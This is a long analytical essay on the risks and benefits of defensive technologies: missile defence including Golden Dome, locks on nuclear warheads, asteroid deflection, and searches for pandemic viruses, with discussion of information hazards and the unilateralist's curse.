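In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow, and the United States planned defences of its own. American engineers were developing missiles that could each carry several independently aimed warheads, and officials justified these partly as a way to overwhelm the Moscow system. Between 1970 and 1975 the US deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. Missile defence was only one of the causes, because planners also wanted a cheap way to cover more targets. Both countries kept adding warheads even after the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each to two sites of 100 interceptors, later cut to one site.

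President Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield that would free people from relying on the threat of retaliation. Soviet officials argued that they would have to build up their long-range missiles if it went ahead, according to a 1985 note by the deputy secretary of state in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The programme never came close to its original goal. A timeline by the think tank CSIS records that George H. W. Bush narrowed it to protection against limited strikes in 1991, and that Bill Clinton turned to defences against shorter-range missiles in 1993.

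George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 so that the US could defend itself against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. One of them, the Sarmat missile, reportedly has the range to reach the US over the South Pole and so avoid much of the American warning and defence network. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) reports that Russia carried out its second successful test of the Sarmat in May 2026.

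In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that its first priority was the narrower task of stopping a "coercive decapitation" strike on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

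The Pentagon aims for Golden Dome to have a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and to be finished in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Congress has already provided nearly $25 billion, but Senate appropriators objected in November to how the Pentagon wants to fund the rest, and they want an independent cost estimate. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does what the president's order describes. Without the space-based interceptors, CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion. Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein has told Congress those interceptors won't go into production unless they are affordable.

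### Nitze's three tests

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, proposed three criteria for missile defences in a speech in February 1985. A defence had to be effective, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defence should cost less than adding the offence needed to overcome it.

According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz wanted deep cuts in nuclear forces and needed rules for deploying missile defences without obstructing those cuts. Supporters of missile defence were suspicious of the rules. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said Nitze had designed them to kill it. General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze on arms negotiations, replied that they were meant to kill only an early and imprudent deployment. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a Nitze biography,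 quotes both men.

The third test, which concerns the arms race, is whether stopping an extra missile costs the defender less than the missile costs the attacker. If it does, building more missiles is a losing strategy for the attacker. If the missile is cheaper, the attacker can always build enough to restore the old balance and leave the defender poorer.

Space-based interceptors show how the test works. They would hit a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning brightly and before it releases its warheads. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small fraction of them are near a given launch site at any moment, and the defender has to pay for all the others too.

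Lair and colleagues estimate how many orbiting interceptors the US would need to defend against missiles from a field of 110 Chinese silos. They assume the missiles burn for 190 seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second can cover 640 kilometres in the remaining 160 seconds. On these assumptions, the US would need 27,319 interceptors, which would cost $118 billion to build and launch. Each interceptor would stay in orbit for only about five years, so replacements would cost another $24 billion a year.

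In this model the number of interceptors grows in proportion to the number of missiles in the field, so dividing by 110 gives the price of countering one more missile. The second row below repeats the calculation with their figures for a North Korean base at nearly the same latitude, where they assume four missiles that burn for only 100 seconds.

| Attacker adds | Extra interceptors | Cost up front | Replacements per year |
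|---|---|---|---|
| One missile with a 190-second burn | 248 | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| One missile with a 100-second burn | 1,412 | $6.1 billion | $1.2 billion |

If a missile and its silo cost $100 million, an invented figure, the defender pays about eleven times as much up front as the attacker. The defence passes Nitze's third test only if the attacker pays more than $1.1 billion per missile. Faster-burning engines make the ratio much worse for the defender, because an interceptor with 70 seconds to spare can cover only 280 kilometres. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5% heavier, so the attacker might pay slightly more per missile while the defender's bill rises nearly sixfold. The attacker could also build cheap missiles without warheads so that the defender wastes interceptors on them.

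The model's assumptions favour the defence. It sends one interceptor at each missile and prices an interceptor at $1.3 million before launch, which its creators call a best case. TWZ reports that CBO's average is $22 million per satellite, and that the 7,800 interceptors in CBO's estimate could engage only ten missiles at once. CBO puts the cost of that interceptor layer at $743 billion over twenty years, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. The system would probably fail the third test against China or Russia even if these estimates were far off.

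It also does badly on the other two tests. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, found that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit, though the weapons that China and Russia have since tested are likely much more expensive. On effectiveness, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reports that the US has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about seventy years without demonstrating that any system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

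Lair and colleagues regard some responses to missile defence, such as faster-burning missiles, as mostly harmless to stability. They worry more about attacks on satellites, space mines and nuclear weapons in orbit. US officials have said that Russia already has a programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit, where a single explosion could disable many satellites.

### The case for a limited shield

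The best case for missile defence concerns small attacks, because a dictator with a few missiles may not be deterred and nobody can deter an accident. In *‘First, we will defend the homeland’*, Soofer (2025) argues for defending the US itself. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thinks Soofer's proposal could stop accidental, unauthorised or rogue-state launches with less risk of an all-out arms race, the Atlantic Council reports. American policy has long tried to limit missile defence to small attacks. In 2010 the Pentagon said it did not aim to upset the strategic balance with Russia and China, but would use its ground-based interceptors against limited launches "from any source", CSIS notes.

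Stopping a small attack could also prevent a large one. If a Russian missile launched by mistake destroyed Chicago, an American president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate. If an interceptor destroyed the missile first, the president would have time to find out what had happened. This matters for existential risk because the war that followed the loss of a city might threaten humanity's future, even though the loss itself would not.

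Defences can even strengthen deterrence if they protect missile silos and command posts instead of cities. Soofer argues that refocused defences would help US nuclear forces survive an attack (Atlantic Council, *Soofer quoted in Washington Post article on Trump’s ‘Iron Dome’*, 2025). In the example above, if B used interceptors to save more of its warheads from A's first strike, A would have less reason to attack. Golden Dome's initial focus on defending against decapitation strikes is partly this kind of defence.

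Defences may also limit the damage if deterrence fails. Saving one city in ten would be immensely valuable, though it would do little to protect humanity from the global effects of the other explosions.

But it is hard to build a shield that rivals will see as limited. Lamb and Grego note that one accidentally launched missile could carry five to ten warheads, and that a rogue Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. A shield that could stop all 100 could also stop all of B's retaliation in the example above. Russia would probably have many more than 100 warheads left after a first strike, so it could tolerate such a shield more easily than a country with a small arsenal. A shield that could stop only one accidentally launched missile would worry rivals much less, and could still prevent a nuclear war from starting by accident.

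### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link interrupts a circuit that a nuclear weapon needs to arm, and restores it only when someone enters the right code. Early American versions had four-digit codes, which a thief could have found by trying every combination. Later versions use codes of up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after a few wrong entries. With ten guesses at a twelve-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of success. Designers bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass it.

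The locks guard only against unauthorised use. Engineers rely on other devices to prevent an explosion in a fire or a plane crash. The locks also can't stop a leader who has the codes from using the weapons, even if a false alarm has misled that leader.

By 1960 the US had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready for take-off, guarded by a lone American soldier. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. In 1974 Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American bombs, came close to war over Cyprus, and American officials worried that one of them might seize the weapons.

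Military commanders had reason to be wary of the locks. They want a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise, and the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also block an ordered launch, because an enemy might kill the people who hold the codes or cut their communications. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force denies this. The US Navy kept coded controls off its missile submarines until the 1990s because it might not be able to reach them in a war. British submarine crews can still launch without a code from shore.

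Officials in the Kennedy administration talked about the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them, and the Soviets did develop their own controls. Sharing the designs has been more contentious. The US secretly helped France with nuclear safety from the 1970s, but the Clinton administration declined to give China the lock technology. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered giving the technology to Pakistan and decided not to, but did help with other security measures.

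Supporters of sharing American locks with Pakistan argued that a stolen Pakistani bomb would endanger everyone, so everyone would gain if the thief couldn't use it. Opponents feared revealing too much about American weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle, because it doesn't recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids helping countries without that status to make nuclear weapons. Pakistan had reason to fear that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch. A compromise is to share the general principles and let the other country design its own lock.

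Better locks might also encourage riskier deployment. Pakistan was widely believed to store its warheads separately from its missiles, which is a strong protection against unauthorised use. A government that trusts its locks may feel free to assemble the weapons and send them to units near the border, where they are easier to steal and an enemy has more reason to attack them early. In Europe, locks probably removed an objection to deploying American weapons without causing the deployment. They made it easier to leave weapons with allied forces, and the American stockpile there grew to about 7,000 by the early 1970s. But the build-up had begun before the locks existed, and NATO had its own reasons, chiefly the size of the Soviet army. The US later withdrew nearly all of these weapons, even though it kept the locks.

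### The seven questions for both technologies

| Question | Missile defence | Locks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Deterrence already restrains most attackers, but not accidents | Guards and two-person rules already gave some protection |
| Benefit | Could stop a small attack, but not an all-out one | Make theft and unauthorised use much harder |
| Partial success | Half a shield may provoke a build-up while protecting few people | Each lock protects the weapon it is on, though thieves may look for one without |
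| Hostile use or abuse | Can give cover for a first strike | Little use to attackers, but strengthen whoever holds the codes |
| Spillover and timing | Interceptors can often double as anti-satellite weapons | Shared designs may reveal something about warheads |
| Behavioural response | Rivals add warheads or build weapons to evade or attack the shield | Commanders may work around the codes, or governments may deploy more boldly |
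| Reversibility | The owner can scrap the shield, but rivals may keep what they built in response | Engineers can change or remove a lock |

Locks and missile defence differ on the sixth question. An American lock doesn't weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, so Russia has no reason to respond. The lock also makes Russia safer from a rogue American commander. The main danger is that the lock's users will become careless, which they can correct themselves. The response to a large shield is up to a rival who feels threatened and can usually add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. In the formula, *r* could then exceed 1, and the shield would add risk even if every interceptor worked as designed.

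## Deflecting asteroids

A spacecraft can make an asteroid miss Earth by changing the asteroid's speed very slightly, years in advance. Unlike a rival government, an asteroid won't respond to the defence, so the main danger is misuse, because someone could also push a harmless asteroid onto a course for Earth. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro described this problem in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), and a chapter they wrote with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan that year called it the deflection dilemma. Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to start looking for dangerous asteroids at once, but thought nobody should build the means to move one until a real threat turned up.

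### The argument

The case rests on five premises:

1. Catastrophic impacts are very rare. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people, but one that large hits only about every 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century.
2. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Hitting Earth is harder than missing it, but not by orders of magnitude.
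3. Suitable asteroids exist. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one called 1991 OA onto Earth in 2070. (The largest bomb ever tested released about 50.)
4. Some people would do it. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive, and a fanatic or a careless technician could also cause a disaster.
5. Waiting costs almost nothing, because a good survey would probably find a dangerous asteroid decades or centuries before it hit.

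The argument is weakest on how likely misuse is. Sagan and Ostro call the yearly probability of misuse unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural catastrophe. According to Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*, Sagan had in 1992 put the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, and thought misuse was almost certainly more likely. Hitler's example shows that a leader may want to destroy even his own country, but we can't infer from it how often such a leader would control a space programme.

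Other countries might catch an attacker in time. A single push of more than about 1 metre per second could break a large asteroid apart, so moving one would take a series of smaller explosions. But Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for explosions 300 million kilometres away, and an attacker might hide them behind the asteroid.

### The comparison with today's numbers

In 1994 astronomers expected to find about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide, and knew of about 100. By August 2025 they had found 874 near-Earth asteroids of that size and estimated that 50 were left, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). None of the 874 is on course to hit Earth in the coming century. The danger now comes from 50 objects instead of 2,000, so the estimated yearly chance of a catastrophic impact falls from 1 in 500,000 to roughly 1 in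 20 million. The estimate fell because astronomers learned that there are fewer of these asteroids than they thought and that the known ones will miss, not because any asteroid changed course.

Astronomers have found 11,373 smaller near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide and think about 14,000 more, or 55% of the total, remain undiscovered. One of these could destroy a city. By current estimates, asteroids of this size hit Earth about once every 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact from an undiscovered one is about 1 in 36,000 a year.

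A deflection system that could stop every such impact would still do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a deliberate impact of the same size by more than the yearly chance of a natural one. The limit is stricter if the alternative is to build the system only after finding a threat, because a standing system then helps only with threats that would arrive before one could be built. The last column below is based on one threat in ten arriving that soon, a figure chosen only for illustration.

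| Kind of impact | Natural chance per year (the limit on added misuse) | Limit if one threat in ten comes too soon |
|---|---|---|
| City-scale, today | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| Global catastrophe, 1994 figures | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Global catastrophe, today | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million |
| Existential catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The last row uses Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per century. This is much lower than the figure in the row above because an impact that killed a billion people would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

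An attacker would also have to wait for a suitable asteroid. Sagan and Ostro estimated that the 100 large ones then known offered about one opportunity a century. At that rate, the 874 known today offer about nine, or a 1 in 11 chance in any given year. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone who controls the technology wants to commit mass murder with it, and a 1 in 100 chance that the plot succeeds. The yearly chance of a deliberate impact would then be about 1 in 11 million, nearly twice that of a natural one.

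The survey's success has therefore strengthened the case against a standing defence for large asteroids. For city-scale asteroids, the limit is more than 500 times looser and the equipment is less dangerous. A 1-kilometre asteroid has about 360 times the mass of a 140-metre one, so a system designed for the smaller asteroid would barely move the larger. Someone could still use that system to destroy a city, but governments with nuclear weapons can already do that.

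### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Asteroids would be very inconvenient weapons. RAND's 2002 study *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* says it would take months at best to hit a target after choosing an asteroid, which gives an enemy time to respond. Aiming is also difficult, because an error of about 1% in the push could move the point of impact by 1,000 kilometres. The study considers asteroids over 1 kilometre wide too destructive to make a credible threat, and a government that wants a smaller explosion can get one much more cheaply from a nuclear bomb.

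*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, adds that an asteroid weapon can be used only once, is hard to hide, and could be deflected away again. Defending is easier than attacking because an asteroid can miss Earth in any direction.

These are good reasons for a government that wants to win a war to choose another weapon. They apply less to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and so wouldn't need to aim at a particular city. Founders Pledge acknowledges that the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of questionable military use, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seems to have wanted to kill nearly everyone. It answers that such people have cheaper options, especially contagious biological weapons. This seems right, and it lowers the added risk considerably, since the ability to move a large asteroid adds little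 if a group that has it could already kill as many people another way.

Pushing an asteroid back is a less reassuring defense, because the defender needs deflection technology too. Once one country can move large asteroids, others have a reason to acquire the ability, and each new owner could misuse it. Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to rely on many countries balancing one another, or to give the United Nations sole control.

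The risk could also grow if mining companies start moving asteroids routinely. People living on Mars could bombard Earth with asteroids without suffering the effects themselves, though Founders Pledge expects that such an advanced society would have better weapons.

### The DART test

NASA first tested deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the impact shortened that by about 32 minutes. Dimorphos was a sensible target because astronomers could measure the change from Earth by timing its orbits, and because the push left the pair's path around the Sun almost unchanged.

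DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second, which can be enough to avert a collision if the change is made decades ahead. An attacker trying to steer an asteroid into Earth would usually need a far larger change. RAND estimates that an asteroid on course to miss Earth by half the distance to the Moon would need a change of at least several tens of metres per second, more than 10,000 times what DART achieved. An asteroid that would pass much closer would need less.

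In November 2026 the European Space Agency's Hera probe sent back the first detailed pictures of the damage from DART's impact. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) reports that the impact turned one entire side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that Dimorphos is also tumbling and that hundreds of previously unknown boulders are orbiting the pair. Scientists had disagreed about whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. They will struggle to predict exactly how another asteroid would react, and this would hinder someone trying to steer an asteroid into a city more than someone trying to make one miss Earth.

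A successful test does not mean we have a working defence, though. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way to deflect the thousands of untracked asteroids large enough to destroy a city.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1% in February 2025 then dropped to almost nothing within days as new observations came in.

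The odds can rise like this even when an asteroid is going to miss. Early observations leave a long strip of places where it might be on the day it passes. If the strip is 100 times as long as Earth is wide, and each place along it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations might shorten the strip to 33 Earth widths, and if Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. A few more observations may shrink the strip until Earth lies outside it, and the chance falls to zero.

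For a while, 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since ruled that out, and the asteroid will pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon, according to The Watchers (2026).

Sagan and Ostro had feared that repeated near misses would frighten the public into demanding defences against threats that didn't exist. In this case, astronomers used telescopes to determine whether the asteroid would hit before anyone had to decide whether to deflect it, and a year later there was still no standing defence.

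### Accidents and unfinished deflections

A deflection system could also cause harm by accident. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from Earth's centre in 2029. If an asteroid passes through one of the small regions near Earth called keyholes, Earth's gravity bends its path so that it hits Earth years later. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, discuss the risk that a spacecraft visiting an asteroid like Apophis might crash into it by mistake and create a future emergency. They think such missions can go ahead if space agencies coordinate closely.

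Engineers can check for some of these dangers beforehand. *Dealing with Uncertainties in Asteroid Deflection Demonstration Missions* (2016) simulated five versions of a proposed test on the asteroid Itokawa. None would have threatened Earth, and some would have slightly increased the asteroid's distance from Earth at its closest approach in 2071.

Stopping halfway is more worrying. If a spacecraft starts to slow an asteroid heading for one country, the predicted point of impact moves along a line across Earth's surface and leaves the planet only when the deflection is complete, as *Threat Characterization* explains. If the spacecraft fails partway, the asteroid hits people further along the line who had been safe. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma" and considers it more pertinent than deliberate misuse. It might well lead to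 a bitter dispute between governments, though for a city-scale asteroid the stakes would fall far short of extinction.

### Building only the safer parts

"Planetary defence" includes several technologies that governments can develop separately. Telescopes find and track asteroids, and probes such as Hera study what they are made of. Small spacecraft such as DART can nudge small asteroids, but moving a large one at short notice would probably take nuclear explosives. The danger of misuse rises sharply towards the end of that list, while most of the benefit for large asteroids comes from the telescopes. The telescopes were also cheap. In 1994, the proposed survey was estimated to cost $300 million.

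The survey is valuable because it gives people time to build a defence against an impact if they need one. This approach works only if the warning time is longer than the construction time. Decades would probably be enough, but the warning could be much shorter for city-scale asteroids. ESA estimates in *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* that astronomers have found only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres wide. One remedy is better telescopes. The LSST sky survey began operating in mid-2026, and ESA expects in its *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) that the number of known objects will grow rapidly because of it. Another remedy is to keep a small DART-style spacecraft ready for launch, which would add little to the danger from large asteroids.

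Splitting a technology into a safer part and a dangerous part also works only if the safer part doesn't provide most of what an attacker needs. An attacker could use a catalogue of large asteroids to choose one as a weapon. Sagan and Ostro expected a complete catalogue to cut the wait for a suitable asteroid from about a century to a few years. But the attacker would still have to move the asteroid, and astronomers are more likely to notice a change in the orbit of an object they already track.

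Long-period comets are the hardest case for this policy. They come from far beyond the outermost planet and give only a few months' warning, which is too little time to build a defence after sighting one. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger. If so, comets could make up most of the remaining danger now that astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids. A defence against them would always have to be ready and able to move huge objects quickly, which is the capability most open to abuse. Sagan and Ostro judged such a defence unaffordable and more dangerous than the comets. They hoped detectors far from the Sun might one day give enough warning to make waiting possible for comets too.

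## Searching for pandemic viruses before they spread

Pandemics usually begin when an animal virus infects a person and then spreads between people. From 2009 the US government paid researchers to look for such viruses in animals before any outbreak. Like the asteroid survey, this work aims to find threats early and use the time to prepare. But a catalogue of dangerous viruses might give an attacker much of what they lack, whereas anyone who wanted to move a catalogued asteroid would still need a space programme.

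### PREDICT and DEEP VZN

The first programme, PREDICT, ran from 2009 to 2020 with funding from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). It aimed to learn what emerging pandemic threats have in common and to help countries stop outbreaks as early as possible (PREDICT Consortium, 2020). Its researchers sampled more than 160,000 animals and people in over 30 countries. The American Society for Microbiology's *Hunting for the Next Pandemic Virus* reports that they found 958 new viruses, including an ebolavirus and over 100 coronaviruses. The project also helped 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people, according to the veterinary association AVMA (2020).

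A letter from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2023) gives PREDICT's budget as $208 million. That is about $217,000 per new virus, though the budget also paid for the laboratories and the training, which are useful whichever virus causes the next outbreak.

USAID's *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021) invited applications in May to run a successor, DEEP VZN. Washington State University led the programme, which had a five-year budget of $125 million and was due to start in 12 countries. Its researchers were to look for unknown coronaviruses, filoviruses (Ebola's family) and paramyxoviruses (Nipah's family), and hoped to characterise up to 12,000 new viruses.

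Officials in the Biden White House warned early on that USAID's DEEP VZN program might accidentally start a pandemic, according to DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety*. Senator James Risch blocked the funding, and he says in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that USAID could not ensure that newly found viruses stayed contained. Donovan Smith (2023) reports in *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* that the agency began to wind the program down in July 2023. USAID said it did so because searching for unknown viruses before they infect people was not a priority. By then it had allocated only about 10% of the money and fieldwork had not begun, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, so nobody can judge DEEP VZN by its results.

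### The case for searching

If governments knew where dangerous viruses live, they could warn people who handle animals in those places or change how markets there keep live animals. In 2020 a group of biologists and disease experts proposed a decentralised system to monitor wildlife markets and other hotspots, as WashU's *Global wildlife surveillance could provide early warning for next pandemic* describes.

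Supporters also hope that vaccine developers could start work before the first patient falls ill. Even a small gain would save many lives if pandemics are as deadly as Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. Their simulations put deaths from respiratory pandemics at an average of 2.5 million a year. In *When models and reality clash* (2024), REPPARE objects that including pandemics larger than any in modern history inflates this average. But even if the true figure were ten times lower, respiratory pandemics would still kill an average of 250,000 people a year.

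### Esvelt's objection

In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, argued to a congressional subcommittee against trying to identify which particular viruses could cause a pandemic. He wants governments to keep doing the earlier work of monitoring the places where people and animals meet and helping people avoid infection there.

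He thinks this knowledge would do little for vaccines. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus beforehand would save almost no design time. Trials take much longer, and to finish them before an outbreak, researchers would have to deliberately infect volunteers with many animal viruses that may never cause one. One can reply that Moderna was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. But those viruses had already caused outbreaks in people, so Moderna's speed supports research on known viral families more than a hunt for unknown viruses.

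The search is also unlikely to find the virus that will cause the next natural pandemic. Esvelt believes there are millions of viruses in nature, of which probably a few hundred could cause a pandemic. If there are 300, all equally likely to be next, researchers who identify one have a 1 in 300 chance of having found the right one. But an attacker could use the identified virus to start a pandemic, whichever of the 300 it is.

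Esvelt estimates that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could make most known viruses. He starts with two million relevant doctorates and assumes that one holder in twenty has the right training and that one in twenty of those is skilled enough. Nearly all of them would be horrified by using a virus to kill people, so the risk depends on how rare the exceptions are.

His figures allow a rough break-even calculation. Five pandemics have killed more than a million people since 1889, or about one every 26 years. The yearly chance that one particular virus out of 300 causes such a pandemic is then 1/26 × 1/300, or about 1 in 7,800. Even if identifying the virus let governments prevent that pandemic completely, one equally deadly deliberate release every 7,800 years would cancel the benefit. Across 5,000 people, that break-even rate is a 1 in 39 million chance per person per year of releasing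 the virus.

This calculation favors virus discovery by assuming that a warning always works and by ignoring laboratory accidents. But it also treats all 300 viruses alike, which counts against discovery. If researchers could identify a virus ten times as likely as the average one to cause a pandemic, the limit would be ten times looser. A vaccine made in response would also protect people against a deliberate release, so a lot depends on whether anyone would pay for one in advance.

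Esvelt thinks it would take some years for anyone else to find the viruses, because small groups can't run such a search and powerful governments have little use for a weapon that would kill their own people. The US was the largest funder, so stopping its programmes could delay the danger considerably. He notes that leading scientists had spent well over $100 million without finding a truly credible threat. This suggests that attackers would struggle to do the search themselves, but also that the American programmes had not yet created much of the danger he describes.

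### Published estimates

The most detailed attempt to compare the two sides is a master's thesis that Esvelt supervised. *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (Jeyapragasan, 2024) uses a mathematical model to weigh the benefits of identifying one pandemic-capable virus against the risks of accident and misuse, with many of the inputs taken from experts' answers. Identifying the virus could save lives by reducing natural pandemics, but the model's expected losses from accidents and deliberate release are substantially larger, making the overall value strongly negative.

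The experts disagreed widely about the chance of misuse and about whether anyone would fund vaccines and drugs in advance. The break-even calculation also depends most on these two inputs, so the thesis is better evidence that the danger could exceed the benefit than that it actually does exceed it.

Existential risk also has to be estimated separately from deaths. Toby Ord puts the existential risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. On those figures, a programme that prevented every natural pandemic would still increase existential risk on net if it raised the risk from engineered pandemics by more than about 0.3% of its current level. Releasing a natural virus would probably not end humanity, but research into what makes a virus dangerous might help someone engineer a worse one. Because such a small increase would be enough, this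 possibility deserves as much attention as the direct misuse of a list of viruses.

### Information hazards

"Information hazard" is Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A ranking of pandemic viruses is a clear example, since a vaccine maker could use it to decide where to start, but an attacker could also use it to choose a virus. A catalogue of a thousand unranked viruses, nearly all harmless to people, is much less hazardous. Esvelt argues that attackers won't bother with a virus unless they are at least slightly confident that it would cause a pandemic, and a ranking would give them that confidence.

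Even if researchers kept the ranking secret from the public, health ministries and vaccine companies in many countries would need to see it. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak cannot be undone.

Scientists also have a career incentive to publish, because controversial work can get into the top journals. Esvelt said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had seen no comparably strong incentive not to publish.

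### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful information may come out even if every scientist means well, because only one of them has to release it. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

For example, suppose several laboratories know the same dangerous fact and must each decide whether to publish it. Publication would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory independently estimates that value, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory wrongly publishes 16% of the time. The table compares how often the fact is published when any laboratory can publish alone and when they publish only if the average of their estimates is above zero.

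| Laboratories | Chance of release if any one can publish | Chance of release if they use the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 97% | less than 0.01% |

Adding judges makes a group wiser if they pool their estimates. If they don't, the most optimistic judge decides, so adding judges makes the group more dangerous. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

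Giving every laboratory a veto would also prevent most harmful releases, but it would block many useful ones. If publication had a true value of +1 instead, all five laboratories would agree to it only 42% of the time. A better remedy is for each laboratory to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. If each published only when its estimate exceeded about 0.8, the chance of releasing the harmful fact would fall from 58% back to 16%. They would still release a useful fact more than 98% of the time, because only one laboratory's estimate has to exceed the threshold.

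This is roughly Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, which asks people in this position to be more reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle. The example also exaggerates the effect if scientists read the same papers and make the same mistakes, since twenty laboratories then behave more like two or three independent ones. Still, the principle suits virus rankings better than it suits most science, because people can end a mistaken delay whenever they change their minds but can't undo a mistaken release.

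### Protections that need no list

Some defences work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper that Esvelt co-wrote, recommends several. They count as defensive in Sandbrink's scheme, and they also help against engineered viruses, which no survey of wild animals would find.

One approach is to monitor wastewater or other samples for any pathogen. An ordinary test detects a known virus, whereas untargeted sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so analysts can notice something new. In an invented example, infections double every three days and doctors notice an outbreak once 1 in 1,000 people have caught it. A system that detected it at 1 in 100,000 would give about 20 days' extra warning. The method matters most for a virus that causes few symptoms at first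 and severe illness years later, because doctors might not notice it until most people were infected.

GCSP gives protective equipment top priority against a virus that spreads fast and kills many people. The workers who provide food, water, power and policing would wear equipment good enough to keep them from catching the virus. Everyone else could stay at home until there was enough for them too. Governments have to buy this equipment before a pandemic, because factories may close during one.

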